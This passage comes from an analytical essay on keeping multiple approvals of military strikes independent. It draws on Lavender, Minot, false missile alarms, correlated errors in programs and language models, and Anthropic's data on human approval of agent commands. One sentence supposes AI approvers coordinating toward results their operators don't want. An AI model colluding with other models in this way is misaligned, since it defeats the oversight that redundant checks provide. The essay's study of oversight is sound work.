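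Ancker and others (2017) found that doctors accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, especially repeats for the same patient. But they found no evidence that doctors' response to a newly introduced alert declined over time. Receiving many uninformative alerts may therefore matter more than months of exposure. The override rates themselves don't apply to weapon approvals, because a doctor usually knows the patient and can correct many mistakes later, while an officer may know the target only from the file.

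### Permission requests from AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents also receive many requests for approval. Claude Code, an AI program made by the company Anthropic, writes and runs software and can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

To compare human review with an automated check, the company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one request in each with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

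If approvers missed as much as these testers did, matching one approver who misses 10% would take 16 independent approvers who all had to agree. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but fatigue could also explain it, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. In any case, most testers missed the command even early on.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the requests with the automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers may also have cared little, because the code wasn't theirs.

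The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. It missed 116 commands, and they caught only 6 of those, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

An officer who approves strikes has far more reason to read than these testers had. The result probably applies best to small, repetitive steps before a strike, such as confirming hundreds of a program's labels on vehicles. A mistake there feels minor to the person who makes it, but everyone later in the process may rely on the label.

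### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation of routine approval in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for listing suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender scored nearly every resident from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and that it listed as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in October 2023 (Abraham, *‘Lavender’*, 2024).

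By their account, intelligence staff first checked several hundred of its suggestions by hand and found that about 90% were right. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he checked dozens of suspected junior militants a day, spending about 20 seconds on each just to make sure the person was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This check did not cover the expected harm to civilians, which was considered separately.

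B. said most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking for a male voice could hardly have caught these mistakes, however carefully the officer listened, because the new user was also male.

B.'s account partly fits habituation. He says officers checked more at first and relaxed as the system kept getting it right, while superiors shouted for more targets. But he also describes a policy under which the army no longer required a fuller check, so telling officers to concentrate harder would have changed little.

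Another officer defended the policy by saying that verifying every junior militant wasn't worth the time and manpower. B. added that he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Testing a sample was a sensible way to decide how far to trust Lavender, but a 10% error rate is much too high to justify skipping the check. Suppose a proper check would catch 90% of the mistakes and wrongly clear 5% of real militants. Leaving aside the time it took, the check would be worthwhile if a wrongful strike were more than half as bad as a wrongful refusal.

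The 10% figure also applies only to the score threshold the army used to identify targets when it drew the sample. According to B., officers lowered that threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and at times the list included police and civil defence workers. The error rate could then have been well above 10%.

An Israeli intelligence officer, quoted in The Conversation, said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". If a proper check took half an hour per name, 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts could have reviewed 37,000 in about 46 days. So a review was probably feasible, but not at the pace the army wanted.

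The Israeli military (IDF) rejects Abraham's account. It told the *Guardian* that the system is just a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts partly agree. Both include a human check after the software, but they differ on what it involved, and the IDF's directives are weak evidence of what analysts did under pressure.

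Human Rights Watch (2024) found evidence against the military's claim about prediction. In a 2023 presentation, an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. But it couldn't document to what extent the army combined its tools with other intelligence, so the evidence for the 20-second check is still what the officers told Abraham.

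Later testimony adds less about that check than the number of witnesses might suggest. In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli witnesses. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the witnesses don't all corroborate one another, because they discuss different subjects. For example, one describes an AI system for identifying Hamas members, and another describes soldiers burning homes. Abraham says the filmmakers verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ co-director to Israeli TV*.

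The military's main reply is that these witnesses saw only the beginning of the process. An official quoted in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) described seven stages and said that the witnesses all worked in the first. According to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, the military says that reviews by planners, lawyers and commanders have led to demands for more intelligence. The objection is reasonable because an analyst at the first stage may not know how often later stages stopped a strike. But the number of stages doesn't show how often anyone rechecked an identification, and only a recheck could have revealed that someone other than the target had the phone.

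According to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, former intelligence staff told *Haaretz* that the Israeli military brought in reservists with no intelligence experience to look for minor targets. One said the reservists marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. If so, some of the careless identification had little to do with Lavender.

The army may also have received little feedback. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a report by TRT Haber, a Turkish state broadcaster openly hostile to Israel, summarises a later +972 investigation. The investigation found that the military recorded as a "terrorist" everyone it killed after an algorithm had marked them. If so, officers who read the records would have seen no mistakes and had no reason to check more carefully.

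### Six warheads from Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles hung in two groups of six, each on a pylon that fits under a bomber's wing. All were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but one group carried six nuclear ones. Official investigations and press accounts describe these missed checks:

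1. The crew in the storage bunker had to inspect the missiles on both pylons before releasing them, but didn't finish.
2. The towing crew had to verify what the missiles carried. It arrived early and took the pylons away without doing so.
3. The munitions control centre had to confirm that both pylons were cleared to leave. It approved them without checking properly.
4. The bomber's radar navigator had to inspect all 12 missiles. He looked at the six under the right wing, which had dummy warheads, and signed for all 12.
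5. The pilot had to make a final verification before take-off, but didn't.

The bomber sat at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale on 30 August. That evening, a member of the unloading crew noticed that some of the missiles looked different, and a supervisor confirmed that the warheads were nuclear. The warheads had been out of the bunker for about 36 hours, and nobody at Minot had noticed they were missing.

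The checks failed partly because of a shared cause, an outdated paper schedule in the bunker. It didn't show that staff had swapped one pylon for another, so anyone who trusted it would have expected dummy warheads. But the later checks existed to catch that kind of mistake, and looking through a small window in each missile would have been enough to catch it.

Habituation is a likely reason people skipped the checks, since the flight was one of a series and the earlier ones had gone smoothly. Fatigue is a less likely explanation because the first three failures happened in the morning, near the start of the job. The navigator examined half of the missiles, as in the $s = 0.5$ row of the table, and happened to choose the wrong half.

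These people were approving the movement of missiles, not a launch, and didn't know the missiles had nuclear warheads, so the incident isn't evidence that a missile crew would turn its keys carelessly. It does suggest that even strict rules and serious stakes don't keep people attentive when they believe a job is harmless. Approvers who have come to think of a type of strike as safe could make the same mistake.

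### What a high approval rate proves

A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, though critics often treat it as proof. The US court that authorises secret surveillance in national security cases reportedly refused only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. But its presiding judge replied in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantial changes in about 24% of applications over a recent three-month period. Officials may also hold back weak applications because they expect the court to refuse them.

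That reply explains the approval rate but doesn't show that the court catches bad applications. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four applications. So bad applications could get through, but one case doesn't show how often they did.

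Two officers who each receive 1,000 proposals can have the same approval rate for opposite reasons. Suppose the first works with excellent analysts, reads every proposal, and refuses 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. The second receives far more bad proposals and reads only 14% of what he signs. When he reads, he refuses 90% of the bad proposals and 5% of the good ones.

| | Careful officer | Inattentive officer |
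|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals received | 20 | 200 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Refusals that are correct | 65% | 82% |
| Bad proposals approved | 2 | 175 |

A reviewer who looked only at refusals would prefer the inattentive officer. To tell the two apart, the reviewer needs proposals known to be bad. Given 50 of them, the careful officer would refuse about 45 and the inattentive one about 6.

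The 97% approval rate in Anthropic's figures could mean that nearly all of the commands were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they can be critical, but perhaps plans need changing more often than commands do. The dangerous commands are much better evidence, because testers should have rejected them and most did not.

A military could test whether officers catch bad proposals by inserting known bad cases among real ones or by reviewing past strikes that turned out to be mistakes. Past mistakes are the weaker test, because investigators mostly find the ones that somebody reported. An officer could do well on the reported mistakes and still approve many bad strikes that nobody discovered.

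## When software is one of the approvers

A program applies the same test to its thousandth proposal as to its first, so it doesn't become habituated the way an officer does. Software can take part in approval in three main ways. A rule can require two different kinds of sensor to detect the same thing, have several programs vote, or let a program veto a person's decision to fire but not start an attack. All three lose much of their value if the software makes the same mistake as whatever it is supposed to check.

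### Satellites and radar

The United States has long wanted two kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack, an approach called *dual phenomenology* because the sensors detect different physical effects. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how this worked during the Cold War. Satellites would detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars would then pick up the missile, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it came from the Soviet Union, about half an hour's flight away.

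Satellite and radar sensors are unusually independent. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket motor in satellite data, but it doesn't produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. In October 1979, an old rocket body falling out of orbit triggered a false launch warning from a radar, but it had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

Hart and Goldwater report that officers held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. If satellites produced 78 false alarms a year and radars produced 10, each lasting ten minutes, independent alarms from the two systems would overlap about once in 34 years. Even then, they would probably show missiles in different places.

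The disadvantage is delay, because an empty radar screen can't rule out an attack until the missiles would have come into range, and missiles from a submarine near the coast might land soon after that. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US instruction that allows more false reports in return for faster warning of shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad. That is reasonable when the response is to take shelter, but it would be reckless if the response were a nuclear launch.

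In peacetime, the same instruction requires operators to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before they release a warning about such a missile. This prevents slips, but the same operator takes both actions, so it doesn't provide a second opinion.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the screens showed the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack. The warning also appeared at more than one command post, so it didn't look like a local fault.

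The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that the alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He was about to call Carter when the warning turned out to be false. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses such warnings, took about eight minutes to decide whether an attack was under way. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* indicates that officers compared the screens with the raw sensor data, as they did again the next year, and found no missiles.

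The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter from his defense secretary, Harold Brown, gives this sequence:

1. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles. The number soon jumped to 200, while the other command centres showed none.
2. Within two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines.
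3. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. It later showed 220 that had supposedly all landed already.
4. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference and asked NORAD for its assessment. NORAD replied that there was no attack, because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything.
5. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber crews stood down a minute later.

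The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other centres. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, the fault returned and the bomber crews started their engines again.

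No sensor had malfunctioned in either year. The errors entered between the sensors and the screens, so requiring satellites and radar to agree would not have helped if officers had relied on the same faulty computer for both readings. They avoided being misled because they could also see the sensor data by another route. The chip's random numbers made the screens disagree, so officers could tell that something was wrong. The test data were more dangerous because they were consistent, and each screen that displayed them seemed to confirm the others.

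NORAD afterwards changed the format of its test messages and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other centres. Before the June alarms, Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After them, it told him that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, since people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". He worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one. Such habituation would have the opposite effect, making people wrongly refuse approval.

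### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated a missile launch from the United States, and soon after, four more. According to Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported this to a higher command centre. Gizmodo reports that the cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds while the satellite, the sun and the American missile fields were aligned.

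Petrov later said he doubted the alarm mainly because a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar, which would have detected the missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He compared the alarm with a second sensor, as the Americans did, and with his idea of what an attack would look like. A program that only counted launches would have passed the alarm on, but one that also required a radar detection would have stopped it without depending on Petrov's judgement.

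The common claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. According to Podvig, a confirmed alarm would have led to a conference call that probably included the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the head of the General Staff. They could have issued a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Nobody can be sure frightened leaders would have followed this procedure, and most of what historians know about it comes from memoirs and interviews. But if they had, the glare from a cloud couldn't have caused a launch, because no explosion would have followed.

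### Programs that vote

The case for having several programs vote assumes that separate teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with a program that makes a firing decision. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks them against up to 15 conditions and signals whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

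Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

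Different students found the same parts of the problem hard, and some made the same mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding errors then gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Students from both universities shared mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

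AI programs that write code make many versions much cheaper to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Forty-eight of them produced a version that passed the first 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
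| Cases where two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The AI versions failed together less often than the students' versions did, but almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity had not contributed to the shared failures in their experiment.

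Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single AI version failed on about 387 of the million cases, while a majority vote of three failed on about 131. More than two thirds of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed at all. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million cases. The common-cause formula gives roughly the observed result if a third of each version's failures came from a cause that misled all of them.

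These programs all calculated from the same correct data, and each case had a definite right answer. Three targeting programs would have to interpret blurred pictures and apply rules such as "directly participating in hostilities", which are much more ambiguous than geometry, so they would probably share more of their mistakes. Voting also can't correct a mistake in the specification. If an officer tells all three programs to treat any vehicle with tubes on its roof as a launcher, all three will correctly follow that instruction and approve a strike on a lorry carrying pipes.

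### Language models that share mistakes

Choosing AI models from different companies doesn't make them independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and others compared more than 350 language models. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong, so two models wouldn't look similar just because both knew the right answers. With four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. On one set of questions, the tested models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

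Models from the same developer or with the same basic design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. Part of the reason may be that one wrong answer is closer to the truth than the others, so good models tend to choose it. That explanation doesn't apply when an approver can only say yes or no, because the only possible error on a bad proposal is to approve it.

A headquarters that picks the two most accurate models may get less protection than it expects. Suppose the two best models each approve 10% of bad proposals, but the second approves half of the bad proposals that the first approves, so 5% get past both. Replacing the second model with a weaker one that approves 20% of bad proposals, but whose mistakes are independent of the first model's, would reduce that to 2%.

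*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and others, examines what happens when one model grades another. Their measure of similarity also counts agreement on right answers, uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In one test, a Google model judged the answers of 38 models to about 8,700 questions each. Judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, and more capable models made more similar mistakes.

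Neither study tested models on decisions about targets. But if one model nominates targets and a similar one reviews them, the reviewer may well accept arguments it would have made itself. AI approvers might also coordinate to reach a result their operators don't want, in which case their agreement would provide very little protection.

### A program that can only refuse

The safest-looking role for software is to veto attacks that people have ordered. If the program works badly, it can block proper strikes, but it can't cause a strike that nobody ordered. The best-known design is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues described in 2009. They designed it to check attacks that a robot proposes, but a similar program could check a person's order. It works in four steps:

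1. It turns data from sensors and other intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is within the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares these with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the rules of engagement for this mission call for the attack. If they don't, it blocks the attack even if no prohibition applies.
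4. It looks for the weapon and firing position that would cause the least harm to civilians and their property. If no option is acceptable given the target's military value, it blocks the attack.

An operator could override a constraint, but changing the stored laws of war would take two people's permission. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would use the design.

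To apply these rules, the governor needs information on how likely it is that the truck carries a launcher, who is near it, and whether the men beside it are wounded or trying to surrender. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately despite the confusion of battle, and they called this a major assumption. If it is false, the governor will apply its rules to incorrect information.

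Some of the law is also hard to express in this form. A program can easily check whether a target is within 200 metres of a mosque. But to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, it must compare that harm with the target's military value. Someone has to supply that value, and an officer who enters a high enough number can make the program approve almost any level of harm.

The main objection to such a program is that it would give false assurance. Suppose the program had checked the strike on the school in Minab using the same outdated database as everyone else. It would have found no school and no prohibition. A commander who saw that the strike had passed an "ethical" check might then have asked fewer questions, although the program had only repeated the database's mistake.

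Even a program that catches some mistakes could do harm in this way. If an officer approves 10% of bad proposals and an independent program blocks 30% of those, together they let through 7%. But if he relies on the program and starts to approve more than about 14% of bad proposals, together they let through more than the 10% he did alone.

The objection is strongest against a program that claims to judge whether an attack is lawful, and weaker against one that makes a narrow check with its own data. A program that compared each target with a public map of schools could have stopped the Minab strike if the map was right. When it found no school, it could report "no school on this map" instead of "attack permitted". An officer who read that message would know he still had to look for clinics, unmapped schools and people in the street.

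### A person and a classifier in series

Suppose an officer and a recognition program must both approve each strike. As in the earlier examples, the officer approves 10% of bad proposals and 95% of good ones, and the program approves 30% and 90%. The officer watches video from the drone, while the program analyses a radar image taken from another aircraft, so they make separate mistakes. Neither has access to the other's decision.

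Now suppose the program goes first, and the word "launcher" appears on the officer's screen whenever the program approves. The label makes him more likely to see a launcher. Of the proposals the program has passed, he approves 98% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, up from 10%. These figures are invented, but wrong advice also had a large effect on the volunteers in the simulated drone war described earlier.

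For 1,000 proposals, 200 of them bad, the results are:

| | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Wrongful strikes | Rightful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 10% | 95% | 20 | 760 |
| Both, judging separately | 3% | 85.5% | 6 | 684 |
| Both, with the label shown first | 12% | 88.2% | 24 | 706 |

With the label on his screen, the officer and the program together do worse than he does alone, allowing more wrongful strikes and fewer rightful ones. The program and the rule that both must approve have not changed. But the officer's approval now partly repeats the program's, so it multiplies the odds that a strike is good by only about 2.5, instead of 9.5.

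If the officer records his answer before he sees the program's label, the label can't influence that answer, but he can still learn from it afterwards. In this example, he approves 90 proposals that the program rejects, 14 of them bad, and he could review those if the rule allowed a strike to go ahead after a second look. He also refuses 90 that the program approves, 54 of them bad. Letting him change those refusals would let some of the 36 good strikes go ahead, but it would also tempt him again to agree with the program. A cautious rule would let him change his answer only from yes to no.

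If the officer judges first, bad proposals also stay common enough for him to notice. One in five is bad if he sees them all, but only one in 13 if the program has already screened them. Rarity doesn't affect a program, so it can safely go second. The drawback is that the officer has to judge 220 proposals that the program would have stopped.

A person's earlier choices can also cause errors in the program's output. If an analyst points the camera at the truck and uses the program to classify it as one of five types of launcher, the program may have no option for "none of them". The officer would then see the name of a launcher, perhaps with a percentage beside it, and could easily take it as independent confirmation. The program needs to include an option for an ordinary truck.

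## How to keep approvals independent, and what the rules require

Most of the failures described so far have a practical remedy, but a remedy for one often doesn't fix another. For example, hiding the first officer's answer from the second prevents copying but doesn't help if both are watching the same misleading video. The law gives little guidance on which remedies to use, because it mostly calls for human judgement without specifying how many people must exercise it.

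### Separate answers, evidence and duties

A blind check prevents an officer from copying or deferring to a colleague. It takes longer, because he must also examine proposals that his colleague refuses. Telling people to work independently isn't enough, since the nurses who were told to did so for only 1% of doses. Software can enforce the rule by hiding the first officer's answer until the second has recorded his own. The two also need to sit apart so that they don't discuss their answers.

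Giving approvers different evidence reduces the mistakes they share, and the second source can help even if it is much worse than the first. In the earlier example, two careful officers who shared 30% of their mistakes together let through about 3.5% of bad proposals. If the second officer used a source whose errors were independent of the first's, he could approve 35% of bad proposals and the pair would still let through only about 3.5%. This requires another sensor or more research, and a poor source will probably also make him refuse more good strikes.

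Some extra sources take little effort to add. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for an automated check that would use public sites such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to review. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 also envisions AI comparing data from several platforms to corroborate it, which works only if the platforms made separate observations.

A named duty makes it harder for an officer to assume that someone else has checked. A headquarters could assign two officers to each question so that none depends on a single checker. With three officers and three questions, each officer would answer two. If each officer misses 10% of mistakes and they work independently, both will miss a given mistake 1% of the time. This takes twice as much work as assigning one officer to each question.

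### Keeping approvers attentive

Individual feedback reduced loafing among students who supervised a simulated plant. Such feedback is harder to give in war, because investigators can establish which approvers were right about only some strikes, and the work is slow and expensive.

Inserted test cases provide faster feedback because the right answer is known in advance. Airport software already adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether he caught them. Test cases could also help people catch rare problems. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and others found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep spotting targets after they became rare again.

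If an officer receives 200 proposals in a shift, two of them bad, adding 20 bad test cases raises the share of bad ones from 1% to 10%. Reviewing the test cases at three minutes each takes him an extra hour. They also put false data into a live weapon system, as happened in 1979, when American warning screens showed 1,400 missiles. The software must therefore remove each test case after the last approver answers and before anything reaches a crew. The test cases must also vary, or officers will learn to recognise them instead of the bad strikes.

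A limit on approvals per hour is meant to reduce fatigue and time pressure, but the evidence for it is indirect. The testers who reviewed an AI agent's commands caught fewer dangerous ones as their sessions went on, but this doesn't show that a limit would have kept them careful. With a limit of 12 proposals an hour per team, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take four teams on duty around the clock. With three approvers per team and eight-hour shifts, that comes to 36 officers. A headquarters with fewer officers would have to attack fewer targets that day.

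### Making refusal easier

An assigned challenger is meant to counter confirmation bias, and the Air Force's inspector general recommended something similar after the Kabul strike. Experiments give this only qualified support. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate. If a challenger objects to everything, the others learn nothing from his objections. He would be more useful if he had to propose the most likely innocent explanation and name an observation that could confirm it. For instance, he might propose that a truck is carrying pipes, in which case it may well stop at a building site.

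Officers also need protection when they refuse. The person who wants the strike shouldn't write their performance reports or be able to take a refused proposal to another officer without new evidence. If each officer approves 10% of bad proposals, someone who can ask three in turn will get about 27% of them approved. But protection also shelters officers who refuse out of laziness or excessive caution, which is another reason to review refusals.

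A new Pentagon memo requires officials who deny a request to use anti-drone systems to send written reasons to a joint task force, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The announcement lists no such duty for officials who grant a request. The memo covers permission to use the systems, not individual shots, and bases do need defences quickly. But under a similar rule for strikes, an officer would find it easier to approve than to refuse.

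Officers should record a reason whether they approve or refuse. Recorded reasons discourage people from signing without reading, and they let a reviewer see whether an officer examined the video or just repeated the word "launcher". In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who were held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors. But writing for one minute about each of 200 proposals would take over three hours, and tired officers may paste in the same sentence each time. A good form would require a specific detail, such as "four tubes on a frame that tilts".

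### A strike cell with three approvers

A small team, or cell, that approves drone strikes can combine these remedies. An analyst proposes each target but isn't one of the approvers.

| Approver | What he sees | What he must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identification officer | Drone video without labels | What is this, and how sure are you? |
| Surroundings officer | Maps, recent satellite images, public records and a radar track from another aircraft, but no video | What is at this place, and who is likely to be there? |
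| Commander | Both written answers, the estimate of civilian harm and legal advice | Should we attack this now? |

The first two officers work at the same time in separate rooms. If both approve, the proposal goes to the commander, who can refuse it but can't overrule a refusal by either officer. If the target is a building, he must also open the map himself, because otherwise only the surroundings officer could discover that a supposed barracks is a school. The aircrew can still refuse to fire. If the missile can change course in flight, either the crew or the identification officer can divert it.

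If an officer doesn't answer within ten minutes, that counts as a refusal and the proposal expires, though a qualified substitute who hasn't seen the other answers may take over. An approval lasts five minutes and covers only the truck in question, so it lapses if the drone loses sight of the truck. If the drone loses contact before firing, it breaks off the attack, which makes the cell a poor choice for a heavily jammed front line.

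Now suppose the same three officers sign one after another while looking at one screen, where a program has already labelled the truck "launcher". The first approves 10% of bad proposals and 95% of good ones. The second sees that signature and approves 60% of the bad proposals that reach him and 99% of the good ones. The third approves 80% of the bad proposals that reach him and 99.5% of the good ones.

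In the separated cell, the identification officer also approves 10% and 95%. The surroundings officer has weaker evidence and approves 35% and 95%. The commander approves half of the bad proposals that reach him and 97% of the good ones. All these figures are invented. For 1,000 proposals, 200 of them bad, they give:

| | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Wrongful strikes | Rightful strikes |
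|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three signatures on one screen | 4.8% | 93.6% | 9.6 | 749 |
| Separated cell | 1.75% | 87.5% | 3.5 | 700 |

For a target that stays where it is, the separated cell prevents about six wrongful strikes and blocks about 48 rightful ones, so it is better if a wrongful strike is more than about 8 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

Delay also matters for the truck, which stays in view for another 20 minutes on average. If the separated cell takes 13 minutes from start to finish and the shared screen takes 10, the truck is still in view at the end 52% of the time with the cell and 61% with the shared screen. The break-even ratio then rises to about 22. Many commanders would still choose the separated cell, but the choice is closer than it appears in the first table.

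### How many test cases are enough

To measure how often all three approvers make the same mistake, testers have to give them proposals known to be bad. The number of proposals needed depends on the error rate the test has to rule out.

Suppose a military wants evidence that the cell approves fewer than one bad proposal in 1,000. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent test cases is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim at 95% confidence, $n$ must be large enough that a cell with a rate of $p$ would pass without a failure only 5% of the time:

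$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With $p = 0.001$, the test needs about 3,000 bad cases, with none jointly approved. If one is jointly approved, the test needs about 4,700. At 20 test cases per shift, 3,000 cases would take 150 shifts.

Even a good cell could easily fail. If it approved one bad proposal in 2,000 on average, half the allowed rate, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake. A cell as good as the one in the table would approve about 52 of the 3,000.

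A smaller test can reveal whether approvers share mistakes. Suppose two officers review the same 500 bad cases and each approves 10%. They will both approve about 5 of the same cases if their mistakes are independent, but about 17 if 30% of their mistakes have a common cause. The chance of ten or more joint approvals is about 3% in the first situation and 98% in the second. The test can therefore show that a second approval is adding much less than it should, although it can't show that the error rate is below 0.1%.

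The test also needs good proposals, because officers who refuse everything would never approve a bad one. About 500 good proposals would be enough to estimate an approval rate near 87% to within three percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the bad proposals officers will actually receive. Testing officers on 3,000 pictures of pipe lorries shows little about how well they would recognise a school, and 3,000 variations on 30 scenes provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate cases. The people who write the test may also share the approvers' blind spots. If they took their "right" answers from the outdated database, an officer who correctly spotted the school would lose marks.

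Exercises also differ from combat. An officer who knows he is being tested may read more carefully, and he hasn't spent the week under fire or lost a friend the day before. Inserting test cases into real shifts removes some of these differences, but an enemy can still invent a decoy that no test contained. A military should therefore treat a good test result as a best case and keep testing after the cell starts work.

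### The American directive

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop. He gives the example of a missile that finds an enemy aircraft by itself after launch. In his view, the commander who authorises the use of force and the operator who fires the missile provide the necessary human judgement, even though nobody can override the missile afterwards.

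The directive does require multiple approvals for some types of weapon. Three senior officials must approve these weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from these reviews, as are non-lethal ones. The reviews could well stop an unreliable design. But once the officials have approved a weapon, it may carry out thousands of attacks that they know nothing about.

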